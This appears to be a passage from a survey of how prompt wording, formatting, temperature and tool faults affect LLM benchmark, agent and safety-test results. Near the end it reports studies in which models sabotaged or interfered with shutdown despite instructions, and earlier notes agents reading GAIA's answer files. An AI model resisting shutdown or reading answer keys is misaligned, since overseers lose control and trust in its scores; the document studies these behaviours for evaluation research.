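Adding versions made the model rankings more reliable. Rankings based on a single version agreed poorly with one another, and going from one version to ten raised Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, by more than 0.35 on average. Fifty questions in two versions each gave about as reliable a ranking as 100 questions in one, which is useful when new questions take a lot of work to write.

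### Over 250 million outputs

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) used the largest grid and provides more than 250 million model outputs for other researchers to analyze. It combined 13 phrasings of the instruction, six ways of labelling the options (such as Roman numerals or Greek letters), seven separators between the options, six orders of the options, and zero or five examples, for a total of 6,552 versions of each question. It tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 7,800 multiple-choice questions from 78 datasets, which took about 5,000 hours of GPU time.

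One model, OLMo, had accuracy ranging from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag. Letter and position preferences probably explain much of this range. At least one of the orders always puts the correct option first. A model that nearly always picks the first option would score close to 100% under that order, and close to zero under an order that never puts the correct option first.

The main effects, which Habba and colleagues calculated by averaging accuracy over all the other settings, were much smaller. For Mistral-7B, the best and worst phrasings differed by 8 points. The effects also depended on the model. Greek letters were the best labels for OLMo but only the third best for Mistral.

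Adding five examples interacted with the other settings by narrowing the range of accuracies across them, although the range still exceeded 20 points in the plotted datasets. A test with examples in every prompt will therefore tend to show less sensitivity to labels, separators and phrasing than a test without them.

Habba and colleagues also simulated a developer who can try only some of the zero-shot prompts. Choosing the best value for each setting separately, such as the label style or the separator, gave better results than copying the best complete prompt seen so far, unless the developer had tens of millions of outputs. This suggests that interactions among these settings are moderate, because strong ones would make the separately chosen values work badly together. It is only weak evidence, however, because an average over many prompts is also less affected by luck than the score of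 a single winning prompt, which would favor separate choices even if the interactions were sizeable.

### A grid of 24 configurations

In February 2026, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues combined variations in paraphrasing, demonstrations, temperature and noise. Ashury-Tahan also led the work on tables.

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Wording | The original prompt, or one paraphrase written by a language model |
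| Demonstrations | Two or four |
| Noise | None; another character, such as a tab, in place of every space; or a random string of 70 characters at each end |
| Temperature | 0.2 or 0.6 |

The researchers tested the 24 combinations on nine open-weight models: two sizes of gpt-oss, Mistral Large 3, three Llama models, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V2.5 and phi-4. They took 100 questions from each of six datasets, for a total of 129,600 answers. Besides IMDB, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, they used BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and RewardBench, in which the model judges which of two replies is better. They told the models to give only the final answer, and ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces when comparing answers.

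Their main finding is that strict agreement rises with accuracy. Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, a linear fit on accuracy explains 92.4% of the variance in agreement. The slope is 1.05, so a pair with 10 points more accuracy has about 10.5 points more agreement. On IMDB, the models had accuracies of 95% to 97% and agreement of 81% to 94%. The researchers conclude that models become robust on a task once they have mastered it. They suggest that robustness may need less separate study, and that models are already reliable enough to deploy on older, easier tasks.

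Most of the 92.4% reflects differences between the datasets, whose average accuracies run from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB. Accuracy predicts agreement much less well among models on the same dataset. On IMDB, the models' accuracies span 2 points, for which the fitted line predicts a 2-point range of agreement, but the actual range was 13 points. Some of that spread is due to chance, since each score is based on 100 questions.

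The difference in agreement between the two gpt-oss models on BoolQ is unlikely to be due to chance. Their accuracy differed by about a point, but the larger model gave 24 matching answers on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on only 56%. On MMLU, a 6-point gap in accuracy went with a 40-point gap in agreement. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report these cases and describe differences between models as modest compared with the overall trend. However, the overall trend is of little use to someone choosing between these two models for a task like BoolQ.

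### Support from the table benchmark

The researchers also reanalyzed the published scores from the table benchmark. In most of its tasks the model writes its answer, and the benchmark measures robustness differently. On WikiTableQuestions, most models scored 80% to 90% and had robustness of roughly 75%. On FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports, models typically scored 40% and had robustness of 50%.

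They report a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness, which matches the correlation across the 14 models' overall scores. Because those scores all cover the same ten datasets, the correlation shows that better models were steadier, but does not show the researchers' claim that easier tasks produce steadier answers.

On FinQA alone, the relationship disappears, with a correlation of about −0.1 across the 14 models, calculated from the published scores. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest robustness, 63%, but solved only 4% of the problems. Like strict agreement, the benchmark's measure gives high scores to models that fail consistently.

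### A baseline that is too low

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rule out chance because agreement far exceeds their random baseline, but that baseline is the lowest possible for a given accuracy (see the section on scoring).

The comparison proves little, even in their most extreme case. Llama 4 Scout had an accuracy of 88% on BoolQ, where the baseline is about 5%, and its agreement was 70.4 points above that baseline, or about 75%. A model that always got 75 of the 100 questions right and had a 52% chance on each of the other 25, whatever the prompt, would have the same expected accuracy and an agreement of 75%. Yet all of its unstable answers would come from random sampling and none from the perturbations. For the four harder datasets the baseline is practically zero, so a model beats it by always answering a few questions the same way.

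The grid does not repeat any configuration, so it cannot provide the fairer baseline described earlier, but it contains 12 pairs of configurations that differ only in temperature. If these pairs disagreed almost as often as pairs that differ in wording or noise, most of the instability would come from sampling. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues do not report this comparison, although it would need no new model runs.

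### Are the variations interchangeable?

The researchers also claim that different types of perturbation are "largely equivalent" and may simply be different ways of adding noise to the task. They base this on an analysis of variance for each dataset, in which about 70% of the tests showed no significant effect and eta squared never exceeded about 0.005.

The sums of squares printed in the paper can be converted into points of accuracy. Dividing a setting's sum of squares by the number of answers gives the variance in average accuracy between its options, assuming that each option has the same number of answers. On RewardBench, the factor labelled "prompt variation" has a sum of squares of 20.98 across 21,600 answers, so the variance is 0.00097 and the standard deviation is 0.031, or about 3 points of accuracy. The table gives the same calculation for every setting.

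| Dataset | Average accuracy | Noise | Demonstrations | Wording | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 97% | 0.2 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.1 |
| BoolQ | 92% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | under 0.1 |
| MMLU | 76% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| RewardBench | 73% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 61% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPQA | 45% | 0.5 | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.3 |

"Prompt variation" appears to be the noise setting, because the values printed for five datasets imply that it has three options. The values for RewardBench imply a fourth option and about 100 extra answers. The paper does not explain either, so the 3-point figure is approximate.

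A standard deviation of 3 points between noise settings can matter, even though the eta squared is only 0.005. Eta squared is this small because the total variance also includes the difference between easy and hard questions, which is far larger. If two of the noise settings had equal accuracy and the third was worse, the gap would be 6.6 points. Six of the nine models scored between 74% and 78% on RewardBench, so comparing one model's score under the worst setting with another's under one of the other settings could easily reverse their order.

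The analysis also suggests that the settings are not equivalent perturbations. Noise had a significant effect on four of the six datasets and the number of demonstrations on three, while wording and temperature had no significant effect on any. Those two null results may be due to the options tested rather than to wording and temperature in general, since the experiment included only one paraphrase and a narrow range of temperatures.

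A small average effect would not make the perturbations interchangeable, since it can hide many changed answers. On BoolQ, no setting had a standard deviation above 1 point, yet the smaller gpt-oss model changed its answer at least once on 44% of the questions. The analysis also pools all nine models, so a type of noise that helps some and hurts others would appear to have no effect. The published tables list no interactions, although the grid was well suited to finding them. The analysis does not treat model or question as a factor, so differences between models and between questions count as unexplained variation, which makes real effects harder to detect.

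The evidence suggests that perturbations are not interchangeable, because they can differ in how many answers they change and in which questions and models they affect. Qwen-2-7B was very steady under resampling but very unsteady under rewording. The long-context experiments in the previous section found that different kinds of irrelevant text disturbed only partly overlapping sets of questions. Different changes of vocabulary also have different effects. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes lowered accuracy by 7% to 36% of its original value in seven models, and in six of them did more harm than mildly toxic language.

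Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite the table benchmark here too, because none of its rearrangements was consistently harder than the others. That finding also comes from comparing averages and win rates, and all four rearrangements change the layout of a table, so the result is weak evidence on whether a typo is equivalent to a higher temperature.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a stricter rule, treating prompt variants as interchangeable only if they keep the task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method the same. It treats temperature and model as separate, fixed choices. Averaging over more prompts at one temperature cannot remove the effect of choosing that temperature, so a tester has to repeat the measurement at other temperatures and report how much the result changes.

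### What a wider grid could change

Each setting in the 24-configuration grid covers a narrow range, and a few changes could make the same models look much less stable.

Wording is the clearest case, because each dataset has only one paraphrase. Suppose a model keeps the same answer on 90% of questions with the current grid, and each new wording changes the answer to 3% of the questions that were stable until then. After eight more wordings, the model would keep the same answer on only 71% of questions. The 3% is invented, but the earlier results with six versions of each question suggest that it is not extreme.

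A temperature of 1.0 would probably lower agreement too. Two of the nine models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, were also tested in the repetition experiments described earlier. Both were less consistent at 1.0 than at 0.3, and Qwen's consistency dropped more.

Replacing or reordering the demonstrations would be a stronger test than increasing their number from two to four. The present grid also doesn't vary the order of the answer options. Nalbandyan and colleagues found that reordering the options on MMLU-Pro changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer in 23% of the pairs they compared.

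The link between accuracy and agreement might well hold in a wider grid, since the added variations would probably change answers to hard questions more often than answers to easy ones. The advice about deployment is less likely to hold, because it depends on how high agreement is, not just on whether it rises with accuracy. A developer cannot predict from 90% agreement over 24 mild configurations how well answers will agree across thousands of differently worded requests.

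Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out closed models because of the cost, and that the pattern may not hold for very different architectures, training methods or kinds of task. They also left out tool use, where a model takes a series of actions and an early change can affect every later step.

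## Tests on agents, and whether accuracy brings robustness

Most of the experiments so far asked a model for a single answer. An agent is a language model that acts through tools. It might search the web or query a booking database, read the result, choose its next action, and repeat this dozens of times to finish a task. Much of the text an agent reads comes from its tools, and this can vary too. A company may rename a database field, dates may arrive as "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15", and a search service may time out. Testers need to vary these things as well as the wording of the request.

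### How small changes add up over many steps

Suppose a perturbation has a probability p of changing what the agent does at any one step, independently of the other steps. The probability that it changes at least one of n steps is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

| Chance of a change per step | Over 5 steps | Over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% |
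| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% |

A model that changes 1% of its answers would look very stable on a question-and-answer benchmark, but if it changed 1% of its steps as an agent, nearly one in five 20-step tasks would have at least one changed step.

An agent can still complete a task when some of its steps change. If it looks up the flight before the customer's profile, it may make the same booking. It may also notice a mistake and correct it. If it repairs half of the changes, a 1% chance of a change at each step does as much harm as a 0.5% chance without repairs. But some early mistakes spoil everything that follows, such as misreading a date and then searching for flights on the wrong day.

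### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from April and May 2026.

The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files or running code, and each has one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. They kept 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

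The agents attempted each unchanged task five times. The temperature was zero for models that have the setting, while reasoning models ran at their defaults. The researchers then introduced three kinds of perturbation:

- **Rewording:** GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task.
- **Format changes:** A program changed the names and data formats in the tools. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".
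- **Tool faults:** A program interrupted tool calls with a probability of 0.2, imitating timeouts, server errors and similar failures.

Each robustness score is the accuracy with the perturbation divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. (Before the cap, this is 1 minus the drop rate described earlier.)

The table gives results for seven of the models, with GAIA before the slash and τ-bench after it. The figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

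| Model | Accuracy | Tool faults | Format changes | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% / 20.5% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% / 60.3% | 0.62 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.73 / 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% / 79.5% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% / 59.0% | 0.97 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% / 71.8% | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
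| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% / 82.1% | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% / 80.8% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.92 |

Tool faults and format changes reduced most models' accuracy only slightly, but the effect of rewording varied widely. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, and all 15 kept at least 91% after format changes. After rewording, they kept between 66% and 100%, averaging 82%. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 96% and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, kept 77%. (The two models' rows can be identified from the paper's description of their calibration.) Chance is unlikely to explain the low rewording scores, because it would affect the other two scores in much the same way.

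The τ-bench scores are less certain. All the τ-bench accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/78, which fits three runs of 26 tasks rather than the five runs the paper describes. GPT-5.2's rewording score of 0.87 corresponds to 41 successes in 78 attempts, down from 47 before rewording. That drop of six could come from just two tasks that the agent always solved before rewording and never solved afterwards.

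Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rewording score of 0.92 on all 50 airline tasks and 0.79 on the 26 checked ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a tool-fault score of 1.00 on all 50 and 0.78 on the 26. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents vary with which tasks are sampled and how hard they are, and that an agent may appear better only because it suits particular tasks.

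According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an audit before final publication found that agents could read GAIA's correct answers in a file on their system or look them up on websites that host the benchmark. An agent that finds answers this way would probably look robust to almost any rewording of the question. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version, so its figures are more trustworthy than those in earlier drafts.

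### How severe the faults and format changes were

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but stumble over wording. It is less surprising given how mild the tool faults were. In the printed code, the program that interrupts a tool call also retries it up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail:

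```
0.2 * 0.7 * 0.5 * 0.3 = 0.021
```

The agent therefore gets a failure from about 2% of its calls, not 20%. An agent that makes 20 calls has a 35% chance of getting at least one failure. It can then call the tool again, with a 98% chance of success. The paper attributes the retries to the agent, but the code makes them automatically.

Nine in ten of the faults are also easy to recognize, because they are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or failed connections. The rest return incomplete, malformed or empty data, which an agent could mistake for a real result. A truncated list of flights, for example, might lead it to tell a customer that no afternoon flight exists. If the code works as printed, bad data of this kind reaches the agent in about 0.2% of calls. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent would cope with a tool that often returns bad data.

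The format changes were moderate too. The published scores come from the medium level of three, which changes naming styles, dates and times, and wraps the tool's response in an extra layer. Models have presumably seen all these conventions many times in code. The severe level would be harder because it adds irrelevant text and abbreviates names, turning "flight_number" into "flt_no". Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover larger changes, such as moving a database to a new structure.

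On GAIA, the format changes also alter the question. For example, one question becomes "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you." The format score therefore partly measures robustness to prompt noise, and the models did well on it.

### Four strengths of paraphrase

The researchers defined four levels of rewording and raised GPT-4o's temperature for the stronger ones to get more varied paraphrases.

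| Level | Temperature | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 | Synonyms, formality, active or passive voice, small changes of structure |
| Medium | 0.8 | Order of the information, sentence structure, point of view |
| Strong | 0.9 | A complete rewrite in a conversational style, with some information only implied |
| Naturalistic | 0.9 | Typos, abbreviations, missing capitals, sentence fragments |

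As the paraphrases go from mild to strong, they move further from the original sentence, and the agent has to infer more of the request. The naturalistic level imitates hurried typing, so it combines paraphrasing with prompt noise. In τ-bench, the simulated customer also keeps the same style for the rest of the conversation.

All the published rewording scores use the naturalistic level. Rabanser and colleagues do not compare results between levels, so it is unclear whether agents lose more accuracy as rewording gets stronger or how much of the loss comes from typos.

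Stronger rewording also makes it harder to preserve the meaning. The only filter the paper describes removes leftover formatting and paraphrases shorter than ten characters. One example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A naturalistic paraphrase names both France and Paris, so the agent only has to find the population. In another example, a customer has three checked bags, but a strong paraphrase says "a few bags with me" and gives the total as three, without saying they are checked. An agent could sensibly ask whether the customer wants to check them, but may score lower for it. Faulty paraphrases can therefore raise or lower the score, and the drop on GAIA combines their effect with that of the wording.

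Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench because the agent is freer to choose its own steps. A customer's request to cancel a flight leads to much the same few database operations however the customer phrases it. A web search can go in a different direction after a small change of wording, and each later step builds on what the agent has found. The averages, about 0.82 on GAIA and 0.90 on τ-bench, fit this explanation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on τ-bench.

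Even without perturbations, agents often take different paths when they repeat a task. The study compares the lists of actions from two runs of the same task and counts the edits needed to turn one list into the other. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, the number of edits was almost half the length of the longer list. Across the models, the types of action varied less than their order. A perturbation may add little to this variation, so testers need repeated unperturbed runs here too.

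### Three findings that seem to conflict

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues concluded from their grid of 24 configurations that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only slightly, and that robustness was not systematically related to task difficulty. Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text, found that instability grew during parts of a model's training even as accuracy rose.

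Some of this conflict comes from the measures. Consider two invented agents that attempt 100 tasks with the original wording and again with a paraphrase:

| | Solved, original | Solved, reworded | Solved both times | Capped ratio | Same correctness both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 30 | 30 | 15 | 1.00 | 70% |
| Strong agent | 90 | 85 | 85 | 0.94 | 95% |

The capped ratio makes the weak agent look perfectly robust, although the agent lost half of the tasks it had solved and gained 15 others. Like other scores built from accuracies, the ratio hides gains and losses that cancel out. Agreement makes the strong agent look steadier, so a study that uses the ratio and one that uses agreement could reach opposite conclusions from the same runs.

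The cap also biases the score against weak models. Suppose a perturbation has no effect, but chance moves the measured accuracy up or down by 2 points. An agent with 80% accuracy then scores either 0.975 or 1, averaging 0.99. An agent with 20% accuracy scores either 0.90 or 1, averaging 0.95.

Repeated failure is another source of confusion. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails across identical runs:

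```
outcome consistency = average of (2p - 1)^2 over all tasks
```

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both score 0.84, although their accuracies are 12.9% and 79.2%. Claude 3 Haiku is consistent mainly because it nearly always fails. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used a strict agreement measure that compares the answers themselves, so a model with low accuracy looks less stable under it whenever its wrong answers vary.

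### Reliability did rise with accuracy

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Across the 15 models in Princeton's tracker, its correlation with accuracy is 0.92, calculated from the published averages over both benchmarks. More accurate models were more reliable by this measure, but only slightly, with 10 more points of accuracy corresponding to 0.026 more reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. In the grid of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, by contrast, agreement rose about one for one with accuracy.

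Even this relationship comes mostly from the predictability part, which has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Some of the predictability correlation is built into the scoring. After each task, the agent states how confident it is that it succeeded, and the score penalizes the squared gap between that confidence and the result. An agent that always reports 100% confidence therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy.

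Robustness had little room to improve. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, already averaged 0.92 over the three perturbations and both benchmarks, because it did well on tool faults and format changes. The gains over 24 months were therefore small partly because the perturbations were mild, and they do not show that newer models failed to become more robust. Harder faults might have revealed a larger difference between the old and new models.

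The finding about difficulty has a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues compared robustness scores across GAIA's three difficulty levels. They describe robustness as largely independent of difficulty, but make an exception for rewording in a chart caption. That leaves only tool faults and format changes, where nearly every model scored close to 1 and no strong relationship could have appeared. Rewording is also the only one of the three perturbations that closely resembles one in the grid of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, so the finding is weak evidence against that group's result.

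### Different tasks and different comparisons

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared datasets of very different difficulty, and their claim about mastery rests mainly on film reviews and yes-or-no questions, where models were right more than 90% of the time. No model in the Princeton study exceeded 80% on GAIA or 85% on τ-bench, so the study doesn't show what happens once an agent has mastered a task. Continuing Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' fitted line down from the film reviews to 80% accuracy gives agreement of roughly 65% to 75%, so by their own account, agents with that accuracy should still be unstable.

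The Princeton study mostly compares models on the same tasks, and in such comparisons its results are closer to those of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues than the two studies' conclusions suggest. On GAIA, accuracy and the rewording score have a correlation of only 0.42 across 15 models, a sample small enough that the correlation could be due to chance. In the experiments by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, accuracy was a similarly poor guide to robustness within single datasets.

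Instability may rise as a model moves beyond guessing and fall again as it approaches mastery, and the results of Zhang and colleagues may partly describe the earlier stage. This would explain why instability grows during pretraining while agreement is high on easy datasets, although nobody has followed one model through both stages with the same measure.

It would not explain why later training made the Olmo and Qwen models less stable with little change in accuracy.

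Differences in measures, tasks and models don't fully explain the disagreement over whether robustness needs much separate testing. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues doubt that it does, but the evidence favors separate testing because models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. Four models in the Princeton study had accuracies between 30.8% and 34.4% on GAIA. After the tasks were reworded, three of them kept 71% to 74% of their accuracy and the fourth kept all of it.

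### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, which would make separate reliability tests unnecessary. They accept this in the limiting case of perfect accuracy, because an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition and can correctly report full confidence every time.

They reply that current agents are far from this limit on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because researchers keep building harder benchmarks. Below the limit, accuracy doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Two agents may both solve 90% of tasks, but one always fails on the same identifiable tenth while the other fails on a different tenth each time. A company can send the first agent's difficult cases to a person, but it can't do this with the second agent unless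 something else signals which cases will fail.

Harder benchmarks do not fully answer the objection, because a company cares about its own task, which may stay the same while models improve. An airline's agent that only needs to process simple cancellations could reach near-perfect accuracy long before agents can solve the hardest research questions. For such a task, it is plausible that robustness will follow from accuracy.

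However, the airline would still have to show that accuracy is near-perfect under the conditions its customers create. An agent that solves every task as originally worded may still fail when the tasks are reworded, so perfect accuracy on the original prompts does not guarantee a robustness score of 1. The objection holds only if "accuracy" includes performance under the rewordings, formats and faults that the agent will meet, and measuring that requires the same tests.

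## Refusals, values and other behaviour under the same variations

Many safety tests have no answer key, unlike benchmarks such as MMLU. They measure how often a model refuses a request, puts one value ahead of another, or flatters the user. If a paraphrase changes a model's answer on MMLU, the tester can check which answer is correct. But if a paraphrase makes a model choose to rescue a dog instead of a camera, neither answer is an error. The model may have no fixed preference, or the two wordings may differ in meaning.

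The behaviour may also be so rare that a few dozen runs miss it. Researchers often build these tests from a handful of handwritten scenarios, so a quirk in one prompt does not average out as it would over thousands of questions.

### When one instruction carries the result

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve maths problems in a simulated computer environment. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down, and some models sabotaged the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment that ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of instructions.

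| What the instructions said about a shutdown | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |

Each version adds information, so these are not paraphrases. Still, a researcher who used only the first version and one who used only the third would describe the same model in opposite terms. The results also depend on how compliance is defined. The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

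According to Google DeepMind, the model resisted shutdown because its instructions were ambiguous, not because of a drive for self-preservation. Compliance stayed at 100% even when the instructions told the model that a newer one would replace it. A commenter objected that a clear instruction may outweigh the model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing them.

Clearer instructions did not stop every model from resisting shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran over 100,000 trials on 13 models for Palisade. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. According to ScienceAlert, eight of the 13 models interfered at least once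 in 1,000 trials when given no instruction about shutdown, and six did so when told to allow it.

### From typos to changes of tone

In mid-2026, participants in an AI safety course spent five days testing whether changes that keep a prompt's meaning also affect such results. They sorted the changes into tiers, from typos and formatting at the surface to tone, sentiment and framing at the deepest level. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of seven prompts taken from tests of honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and attempts to persuade. The team ran 14 models, repeating each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and had other models score the replies.

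They expected larger models to be less affected and deeper changes to have larger effects. The results supported neither hypothesis. The effects varied across models and tests, with the main exception that presenting the request as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, though this was mostly due to a few weak Llama models. A hypothetical framing also arguably changes what the user is asking for.

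In the sycophancy test, nearly every model's scores changed more under the variations than between repeats of the original prompt, so wording had some effect. This was less clear in the other two tests.

Failing to confirm the two hypotheses is weak evidence against them. The honesty and persuasion tests had two prompts each, which gives eight answers for each model under each variation. At a true rate of 50%, eight answers have a standard error of 18 points, so even a 30-point change in one model could be due to chance. Many scores were also already close to 0 or 1 and could move in only one direction.

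### A paraphrase check without an answer key

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, took more care over a similar check. Their benchmark, ProtectionBench, asks what to deal with first in a minor mishap. In one prompt, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in, and whichever the model handles second stays in the water for another minute. GPT-5.6 Sol put the low-risk person or animal first in 31% of its responses and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 47%, while four human raters never did. The researchers do not call either choice wrong. (The human figure is partly built in, because the reviewers who screened the scenes also considered whether they would save the object first.)

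To test whether the result depended on wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of the 285 prompts. Two other models independently checked that each rewrite kept the original's meaning and constraints, read naturally and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either model rejected, which left 262. They read 50 themselves and found no changes of meaning. Four models then answered each rewrite four times. The table shows how often they put the person or animal first.

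| Model | Original | Reworded | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

No change was statistically reliable, either here or in the share of prompts on which a model made this choice at least once in four tries. The study is a good example for others because its filter did not depend on the tested models' answers, nobody repaired rejected rewrites, and the intervals account for all the prompts coming from only 34 basic scenes.

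Li and colleagues caution that the check covers only the rewrites they tested and does not show that rewording in general has no effect. The intervals also do not rule out large effects, since Jev's includes a fall of 22 points. The check left out the three least consistent models, MiniMax M3, dots3-note-prev and Qwen3.5-27B, which made the same choice in all four identical runs on only 25% to 31% of prompts.

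Reasoning effort affected the results far more than wording did. GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31% of responses with reasoning off and in 6% at low effort. MiniMax M3 did so in 44% with reasoning off and in 5% when it could decide how much to reason. The main results use the lowest reasoning setting, on the grounds that the object suffers more damage while the model reasons.

The researchers also wrote ten scenes in which the person or animal was in real danger, and every model chose to help at least 85% of the time. As with the directional tests in CheckList, a tester can check that the answer changes when the relevant facts change.

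### Political positions and values

Political tests usually have a model agree or disagree with a list of statements and convert its replies into a position on a scale. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, four times each. They then reworded the statements by machine-translating them into German and back, which changed the English wording of 53.

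Rewording the English statements moved four of the five models to the right on the economic scale by 0.9 to 2.5 points. This shift is comparable to the difference between the models, whose original scores all lay within 1.4 points of one another. Some of it may come from altered meanings or from running the two versions in separate sessions. The models' answers to the two versions had a correlation of 0.92, but a correlation does not reflect shifts in the same direction on many statements.

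Broad labels were more stable than rankings. All five models stayed on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, but switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models. Some of those pairs were nearly tied. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found a similar pattern with parliamentary motions. Small models sometimes switched between voting for and against when the prompt changed, but the overall ideological picture stayed the same.

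It is unclear whether larger models answer more consistently. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes work by Rupprecht and colleagues with questions from the World Values Survey, in which larger models were generally more consistent but paraphrasing affected every model. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), larger models were more consistent when the answer options were reordered, but not under paraphrase.

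Some studies combine rewording with stronger interventions. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, and the stance stayed the same under every prompting method in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. The methods included giving the model arguments for the opposite side, and a model that changes its position in response to an argument is not necessarily unstable. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) instead varies the type of question. It asks the model five direct questions about each politician's post and also has it reply to the post freely, which shows whether a stated position carries over into ordinary writing.

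### Refusals that change between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1.0 | All 20 runs |
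|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

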